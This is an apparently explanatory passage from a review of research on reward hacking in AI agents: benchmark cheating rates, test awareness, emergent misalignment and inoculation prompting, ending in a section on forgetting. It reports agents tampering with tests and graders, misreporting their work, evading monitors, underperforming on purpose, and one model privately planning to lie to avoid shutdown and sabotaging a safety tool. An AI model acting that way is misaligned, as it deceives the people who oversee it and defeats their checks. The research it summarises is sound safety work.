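| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The share of tasks a model solves is a poor guide to how often it cheats. Of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5 solved the largest share and had a cheating rate of zero, while OpenAI's o3 came a close second in tasks solved but had the second-highest cheating rate.

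The samples are so small that a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%, so the ranking of models with measured rates below 1% means little. Thaman checked by hand 50 runs that the automatic rules had flagged and 50 that they had not. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained a cheat. The rules could still miss new kinds of cheating, so he treats the rates as lower bounds.

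### Did reinforcement learning cause the cheating?

The most striking contrast in the table is between the two DeepSeek models. V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, and the gap was at least 11.7 percentage points in every task family. The models share an architecture and pretraining data, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model.

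This is consistent with reinforcement learning teaching models to cheat, but the two models differ in all their training after pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Some of the gap may come from good habits that V3 learned from example answers, rather than bad habits that R1-Zero learned from rewards. R1-Zero also reasons at length before it acts, which may help it notice shortcuts. A controlled test would start from a single checkpoint and vary only the reinforcement learning.

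Thaman points out that models trained mainly for reasoning by reinforcement learning also cheated more at the other three companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o cheated 0.9% of the time, and its four reasoning models between 6.8% and 11.8%. But these models also differ in ability and training data. The Claude 4.5 models, which had the lowest rates of all, were also trained partly by reinforcement learning, so it does not necessarily lead to frequent cheating.

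Whether training makes a model cheat across problems seems to depend on the model too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce cheating on purpose, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. This was harder than expected with reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models. The researchers suspect that these models tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. In experiments with supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

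### Harder tasks and hardened environments

For the harder variants, Thaman used two to ten times as much data, added decoys and more hidden checks, and tightened the time and memory limits, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. The median successful honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models cheated more. This resembles the invented hard task in the previous section, where cheating prevailed because honest success was so rare, but Thaman only tested the models on these tasks and did not train them.

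R1-Zero had the largest increase in percentage points, but its rate grew only 1.6-fold, while V3's grew 6.5-fold. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore a particularly poor guide to the rate on harder ones. For the models that started at or near zero, the increases are not individually statistically significant, so the evidence is that the rate rose in all 13 models.

Agents also cheated more often in longer chains. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth task is the first that the grader checks against something the agent cannot see, such as hidden data. Thaman suggests that agents turn to shortcuts when they cannot verify their own work. With only five chains of each length per model, it is hard to rule out that the fifth task is simply more difficult.

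He then tested how much cheating depends on opportunity by making the environment harder to exploit. He randomised intermediate results, verified each step, hid files the agent did not need, enforced strict output formats and protected the files used for scoring. Average cheating across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Strict formats and protected files had the largest effect on their own, cutting cheating by 41.5%, and restricting file access cut it by 36.9%.

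SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, also keeps its test files where the agent can read them, so the original environment was not unusually weak. Many developers could expect a similar benefit from fairly simple changes.

Hardening does not change the model, though. In one log-search task, o3 copied the answers from a metadata folder, and when it could no longer reach that folder, it searched the logs as intended. Its weights had not changed, so it could still take the same shortcut in any environment that allowed it. Thaman also expects hardening to become less effective as models get better at finding subtle exploits, unless developers keep improving the environments.

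### When only cheating can succeed

ImpossibleBench, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2025, consists of single-step coding tasks that have no honest solution, unlike the tasks in Thaman's benchmark, which all have one. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while one of the tests expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. No correct program can pass, so any agent that does pass must have cheated, perhaps by writing a special case for that test or by editing it. The pass rate is therefore the cheating rate, and nobody has to search the logs to measure it.

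The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* paper describes its own tasks as measuring the propensity to cheat when cheating is unnecessary, and ImpossibleBench as measuring a capability for fabrication. The distinction is not quite that sharp, because an agent given an impossible task can also stop and report the problem, so one that fakes a pass has shown some willingness to cheat as well as the ability. But the result does not indicate how often the same agent would cheat on a task it could complete honestly.

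How often a model hacks can vary greatly between tasks. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they cannot beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces, and never won a normal game. On Thaman's standard tasks, the same model cheated 11.8% of the time.

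### Rates in December 2026

Thaman's benchmark covers models from 2024 and 2025. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the security firm Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, covers newer ones. In its reward hacking part, 20 models carry out ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data.

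OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. The table's figures come from Gray Swan's own page and from Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, which reports results from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
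| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The ranking at the top is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but sampling error cannot explain the gap between 4% and 60%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

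Gray Swan uses the term "reward hacking" more broadly than Thaman does. According to Faisal, it covers tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that undermines it or crossing a boundary along the way. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

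Some evidence also comes from everyday use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. In around 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in a similar share it seriously evaded monitoring. One agent that was converting a set of tests could not get one of them to work, so it deleted that test and reported the whole set as converted. Not all of these cases are strictly reward hacking, but they show that agents also make work look finished outside experiments designed to tempt them.

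### Do low rates show honesty?

An agent may have a low cheating rate because it works honestly or because it recognises that it is being tested. A small experiment from 11 November 2026 suggests that recognising a test affects the behaviour of at least one leading model. A researcher writing as peralice used a honeypot, a task with a deliberately tempting shortcut, and added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

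*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% without the line to 53% with it.

Fable 5.2 may cheat less when it believes someone is watching, as a reward-seeking model might. A more charitable explanation is that the line made the task clearer. If the environment measures behaviour, the agent may reasonably conclude that its method matters as well as its score. Fable 5.1 changed only slightly, so the line does not deter every model, but we cannot tell from this which explanation is right for Fable 5.2. Under either explanation, a model could cheat much less in a test it recognises than in work it believes is real.

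peralice calls the findings very tentative, since the research took only a couple of days. Because such measurements are expensive, the experiment tried just one added line, which peralice had picked from an earlier post as the most telling. The line is also blatant and unlike anything in a normal prompt. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice changed it after a reader's comment made that description seem less certain.

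The same post gives other reasons to be careful with low rates. On a benchmark that peralice was still developing, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most environments and averaged about 10% overall, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. When the graders flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, the model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. Its descriptions sounded honest enough that peralice at first suspected bugs in the graders.

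Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. It did an unusual amount of work outside the timed part of the program and tuned its solution to the evaluation data. peralice's impression is that the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

Anthropic's own testing points to the same problem. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's safety audit of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript and a judge then scored how far the model had treated the situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts, the score was high enough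 to mean that this awareness had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a low cheating rate for the effect of awareness.

### Why rates from different benchmarks cannot be compared

The cheating rates of o3 on Thaman's benchmark (11.8%) and GPT-6.2 Astra on Gray Swan's (0.8%) cannot be compared directly, because the benchmarks differ in their tasks, shortcuts and definitions of cheating. The gap therefore does not show that OpenAI reduced cheating by more than 90%. A single model's rate can also change enormously when honest work can no longer succeed, as o3's chess results show.

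Even within one set of results, the cheating rate depends on whether it is a share of all attempts or only of passes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks each and checked every run for cheating. Without any warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% honestly. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up 15.4% of all attempts but 37.1% of all passes. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had reported cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs, two figures that also cannot be compared directly.

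Detection methods also vary. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, used three on the same programming problems: tests hidden from the agent, language-model judges, and a check for edits to the test files. Each can catch something different. For example, an agent that writes the expected answers into its program without touching the test files will pass the check for edits but should fail the hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues found the language-model judges highly effective in unambiguous cases. Even a good detector can miss cheats, so UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, presents its cheating figures as lower bounds.

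Prompt wording can also change the rate, by amounts that are hard to predict. Kouremetis found that explicit rules and a threat of automatic failure reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although the warnings increased it in four models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven leading agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and 57.1% of runs involved reward hacking. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid.

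Most benchmarks test agents one at a time, but companies increasingly use them in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When they learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

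## Does learning to cheat in training change a model's behaviour elsewhere?

A model that learns to cheat in training can also start to lie, sabotage safety measures or put its grader's approval ahead of its users' wishes. The extent of the change varies greatly between models and training methods. In one Anthropic experiment the misbehaviour spread widely, while an OpenAI model that cheated about 80% of the time showed no general malice.

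Suppose a coding agent has learned to end its program with the signal for success before any test can fail. It could have learned any of three things:

- **A narrow trick:** The agent ends the program early when it meets this kind of test and otherwise behaves as before.
- **Reward-seeking:** The agent does whatever it believes its grader rewards. It cheats where cheating scores well and behaves well where good behaviour does.
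- **A worse character:** The agent has become more deceptive or hostile in general, even when it has no score to gain. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment, and researchers first described it in models fine-tuned on insecure code.

Each possibility predicts different behaviour outside training:

| Test | Narrow trick | Reward-seeking | Worse character |
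|---|---|---|---|
| A new task with a different loophole | Little extra cheating | More cheating if the model expects it to score well | Probably more cheating |
| A familiar task, after the model's belief about what its grader rewards has changed | Little change | Behaviour follows the new belief | Little change |
| A conversation or task with no score to gain | No change | Little change | More lies, sabotage or harmful advice |

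A real model can show a mixture of these.

### From flattery to reward tampering

The first evidence that cheating could spread came from an artificial experiment. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. Early tasks rewarded it for echoing a user's political views, and later ones for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, which it had never been able to edit in training.

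The cheating model raised its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to raise its reward in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is very probably below 0.003%. Retraining the cheating model not to flatter users made tampering much rarer but did not stop it. Adding general harmlessness training made no significant difference.

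The model had never practised editing its reward, so a narrow trick cannot explain why it did so. Reward-seeking could explain it, because tampering increases the reward, and so could a worse character, because tampering is dishonest. The researchers had told the model that it was in training and had given it a hidden scratchpad for its plans, so Anthropic made no claims about how often models in ordinary use would tamper with their reward.

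### Cheating in real training environments

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) came much closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, using coding environments from Anthropic's own training of its Claude models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, set out the steps, which they later repeated with open models:

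1. The researchers took a pretrained model and trained it further on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, that described ways to cheat on coding tests. In another version, they left out the documents and described the cheats in the prompt.
2. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding transcripts prepared the model for reinforcement learning.
3. Reinforcement learning followed, in coding environments where the cheats worked.
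4. The researchers then gave the model six tests of misalignment and averaged the results.

The documents matter because reinforcement learning can reinforce only the cheats that a model tries. The model could cheat in three ways: returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting with the success signal, or adding a configuration file that interferes with the testing tool.

The model learned to cheat, as expected, but its behaviour also changed in ways unrelated to passing tests. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned. When someone asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down. It then prepared a "plausible lie"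 about wanting to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

If a model had learned only a narrow trick, or only to seek reward, we would not expect it to want to hack servers, because a test suite does not reward that. This result is the strongest evidence that learning to cheat can worsen a model's character. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that the misalignment score rose only after reinforcement learning, and not from the documents alone.

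They then tried to repair the model with RLHF on chat-like prompts. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Chat-like tests alone would therefore have missed the remaining misalignment.

### Giving the model permission to cheat

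MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model sees before each task. During training, some versions warned the model not to cheat and others said cheating was acceptable, but the environments rewarded cheating in every case. The Decoder reports that strict warnings led to far more misalignment and that permission greatly reduced it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the reduction was between 75% and 90%, measured with ordinary prompts that did not mention permission.

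This method is called inoculation prompting. Anthropic already uses it in training Claude, as a backstop in case cheating goes undetected.

Learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour less when the prompt permits the cheating, even though the model practises the same acts. This suggests that the acts alone don't cause the spread. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that models learn in pretraining to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour. On this account, rewarding a cheat that the prompt forbids strengthens rule-breaking more generally, whereas a cheat that the prompt allows is something an obedient assistant could do. Good behaviour might spread in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, investigates this by rewarding good behaviour in realistic situations.

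However, the result does not rule out reward-seeking, because permission to cheat also removes the conflict between the instructions and the reward. The model therefore no longer practises putting its grader ahead of its user.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea in supervised fine-tuning. In one experiment, every training example was a program that produced the right answer for the visible test and failed on other inputs. They added an instruction asking for such programs during training, then removed it for testing. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well, so changing the prompt was not enough on its own.

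The size of the loss may explain why this could work. If a model would write a cheat with probability 0.01, the loss on that example is 4.6, and training changes the weights considerably to reduce it. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is 0.11 and training changes them little. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally suppressed it better afterwards. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, none of the prompts elicited any cheating, so they could not make the comparison.

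Inoculation prompting is sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to draw out the unwanted trait, possibly because the models rejected harmful requests.

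A more serious problem is that inoculation can hide a trait without removing it. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that inoculated models behaved well by default but became misaligned again when told "You are evil", and to some degree when told that they wrote insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues found that much less obvious prompts could have the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked its name in that format. They inoculated models by training them with a prompt that told them to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that prompt, most of the inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler, but they did so nearly every time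 when it was restored. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at substantial rates.

Dubiński and colleagues tested only supervised training, not reinforcement learning, but they did test two features of MacDiarmid and colleagues' training that most of their own experiments lacked. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers from its own outputs, misalignment under the training prompt was 11.6%, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's outputs. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced it from 18.4% to 3.1%. Inoculation may therefore work better in real reinforcement learning than in these experiments, though a developer would still need to test with prompts that resemble the training prompt.

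### Models that cheat without becoming malicious

Other experiments produced frequent cheating but much less damage to the model's behaviour elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family, trained on the same programming tasks. One copy was trained with a weak grader that missed changes to the tests, and by the end of training that copy cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never tried to cheat.

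Both copies scored 0% on a set of 44 questions designed to reveal malice, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. In more specific tests, the cheating copy more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, and it was more willing to remove safety checks that got in the way of its objective. Both tendencies grew in the cheating copy during training and declined in the other. However, the cheating copy was no more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended.

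Only the grader differed between the two copies, so this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of unrelated models. It suggests that the model learned something broader than a single trick but did not become worse in general. A model that has learned to look successful might bluff and remove obstacles whether or not it is malicious. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded o3-mini for bad advice instead, it became broadly misaligned, so the effect seems to depend on which bad behaviour training rewards.

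The effect also depends on the model. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on simple conversations, many unrelated to computing, in which an assistant games its evaluation. The models went on to game evaluations in new tasks, but only some also became misaligned in other ways.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found similar variation when they repeated MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment with four open models. When the prompt described the cheats, all four learned to use them. When only the synthetic documents did, the two Olmo 3 models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not. These are the misalignment rates for the Olmo models after training with documents:

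| Model and run | Average over all tests | Open-ended questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misalignment came from a single test, in which the model could frame a colleague. Two runs of the same model gave rates of 65% and 39%. The 32-billion-parameter model was significantly more misaligned than a copy trained the same way but with the cheats disabled. The result for the smaller model is less clear, because its comparison copy had also become slightly more misaligned.

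Inoculation prompting did not clearly work here either. In a test with one Olmo model, the model disrupted monitors and framed colleagues most often with inoculation prompts. The test is a weak comparison with Anthropic's results because it used a KL penalty, and Golechha and colleagues later found signs that misalignment is more likely without one.

### The grader gap

None of these experiments directly measures reward-seeking. To measure it, Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what models believed about their graders. They used fine-tuning because a capable model might disbelieve a claim stated in the prompt or recognise a test. They trained two copies of each model, each on about 9,200 synthetic documents such as style guides, meeting transcripts and training manuals. The documents described what a grader and some other party preferred,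 but never how an AI model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

In one copy's documents, for example, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If f is a feature of the model's code, G is the grader and D is the other party, then

grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D prefers the opposite − rate of f when G prefers the opposite and D prefers f

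If a model used comprehensions 80% of the time when the grader preferred them and 30% of the time when users preferred them, its grader gap would be 50 percentage points. A gap of zero means the grader and the other party have equal influence, and a negative gap means the other party has more.

The experiment needs a second party. In early experiments with only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using them. A model might similarly adopt its grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. Giving the grader and users opposing preferences rules out that explanation.

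Rates near 0% or 100% can't go much lower or higher, so Højmark and colleagues also report the gap in log-odds between the two copies. The log-odds of a rate R are ln(R / (1 − R)). Rates of 50% and 60% give a gap of 0.41, while rates of 89% and 99% give a gap of 2.5.

The researchers checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, so they already knew which party each version should favour. On short Python tasks, each version showed a gap in favour of the party it was trained to please. The user-pleasing version was less consistent and leaned slightly towards the grader in the three other sets of tasks, possibly because its training had been the least effective.

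The next check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning to cheat by editing test files. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap on the choice between comprehensions and loops from 33 to 86 points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster and more openly. The synthetic documents did not mention editing test files, and choosing between comprehensions and loops has nothing to do with cheating, so at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something much broader than how to edit test files.

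### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose over the run against all three other parties. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some of the other sets.

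It is harmless for a model's coding style to depend on the grader, but its honesty came to depend on the grader too. In one test, the model needed a restricted tool to finish its task and could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

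| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it had read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one late.

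The 9% figure is not reassuring, because it depends on what the model predicts the grader will reward. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it predicts that honesty will score well, then lie in a task where it predicts that honesty will score badly. Penalising its lies might only teach it which situations its graders check.

The increase comes from only one training run of one model, on mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare the copies on a broad set of unrelated prompts. They also had to adjust the documents and training method extensively before the measurement worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either little reward-seeking or a failed measurement. Differences in how convincing the documents were could bias any single gap, but they cannot easily explain why the gap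 grew from one checkpoint to the next.

### Reasoning about oversight

Reward-seeking is also easy to confuse with metagaming. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) uses it to describe a model reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario. For example, a model is metagaming if it considers whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code, even if no such tests exist.

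Reward hacking is a behaviour, reward-seeking is a motive, and metagaming is a kind of reasoning. Any of them can occur without the others. For example, a model may recognise that it is being tested and still do what its user asked, which is metagaming without reward-seeking. A reward-seeker doesn't need to metagame if the task description includes what the grader rewards.

Metagaming also increased during o3's training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In ability tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning was not the cause, since metagaming also increased in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

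Later training had mixed effects. In one test of falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the late checkpoint and the released o3, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where the model was told that a high score would block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the large fall in the first test happened because the model had become honest for good reasons or because it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

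Counting written remarks can therefore miss reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

### Do artificial set-ups exaggerate the effect?

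Most of these experiments made cheating easier to learn than it usually is by planting loopholes, describing them in documents or prompts, or training models directly on examples of cheating. In a typical case, IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four deliberately vulnerable games, including one in which models graded their own answers and learned to claim success whenever audits were rare. Cheating learned in one game often carried over to others, and it passed to new models trained on a cheating model's outputs. These results show what can happen once a model has learned to cheat, but not how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training.

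EleutherAI's experiments suggest that models may not learn to cheat easily. The group tried to induce cheating with many kinds of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the exploits, the settings and the number of attempts. In an example run, cheating increased about five times more slowly than the reward, and some of the apparent cheating came from genuine but faulty attempts to solve the task that passed weak tests. The models learned to cheat quickly only when the prompt told them to look for exploits, a setup the researchers considered too unlike normal training to be useful.

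EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to cheat in new ways, but Qwen's tendency to cheat spread little beyond the types of exploit it was trained on.

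The synthetic documents could themselves cause misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues found no such effect, but Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone significantly increased misalignment in two of their four models, before any reinforcement learning. In those two, some of the final misalignment may have come from the documents rather than from practising the cheats. But Golechha and colleagues also saw some misalignment in models that had learned the cheats from a prompt and were never trained on the documents. They add that descriptions of reward hacking could easily enter real pretraining data, and may already have done so.

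The o3 results are less open to this objection. OpenAI trained the checkpoints for ordinary purposes, and Højmark and colleagues used synthetic documents only afterwards, to measure them. OpenAI reports that successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout that part of the run, so reward-seeking grew without much successful cheating to drive it. The checkpoints often lied or falsified records in tests that pushed them to do so, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no malicious persona in the checkpoints' reasoning. They also gave the model two of MacDiarmid and colleagues' misalignment tests and found no misaligned behaviour in either.

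## Why do neural networks forget what they learned earlier?

Training on a new task changes weights that earlier tasks also depend on, and the new loss does not measure performance on those earlier tasks. How much the network forgets depends heavily on the training data. Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, although several experiments from 2026 show that it can still cause some. Some abilities that seem lost are still stored in the weights, and a little retraining brings them back.

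### How one task interferes with another

Suppose a network has learned task A and now trains only on task B. Each gradient step moves the weights in the direction that lowers B's loss. To a first approximation, the effect of one small step on A's loss is

change in A's loss ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

where η is the step size and g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two losses. The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step on B also helps A. If it is negative, the step makes A worse, which researchers call gradient interference.

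When the network has just finished learning A, it is close to a minimum of A's loss, so g_A is almost zero and this formula predicts almost no damage. The damage then comes from a second-order term:

increase in A's loss ≈ ½ Σ H_ij δ_i δ_j

Here δ_i is the change in weight i, the sum runs over all pairs of weights, and H is the curvature of A's loss, or how sharply the loss bends as the weights move. Doubling the movement quadruples the increase in A's loss. A small movement in a direction where the loss bends sharply can do more harm than a large one in a direction where it is flat.

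### An example with two weights

Take a "network" with only two weights, w1 and w2. Task A needs them to add up to 2, and task B needs the first to equal 3:

- **Loss on A:** ½ (w1 + w2 − 2)²
- **Loss on B:** ½ (w1 − 3)²

The network starts at (1, 1), which solves A perfectly. B's loss does not depend on w2, so training on B alone changes only w1, which rises from 1 to 3. A's loss rises to 2 as a result. The second-order formula gives the same answer, since A's curvature for w1 is 1 and ½ × 1 × 2² = 2.

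At (2, 1), a point along the way, A's gradient is (1, 1) and B's is (−1, 0), so their dot product is −1. By the first-order formula, a step of size 0.1 on B should raise A's loss by about 0.1. The actual increase is 0.105, from 0.5 to 0.605.

| Training | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| B alone | (3, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| B with a penalty for moving each weight | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
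| A and B together | (3, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The weights (3, −1) solve both tasks, so the network had the capacity to do both. It forgot A because nothing in B's loss pushed w2 down to compensate for the rise in w1. Training on both tasks together supplies that push. Developers can do the same with a real network by mixing old examples into the new training data, a method called replay.

### Elastic weight consolidation

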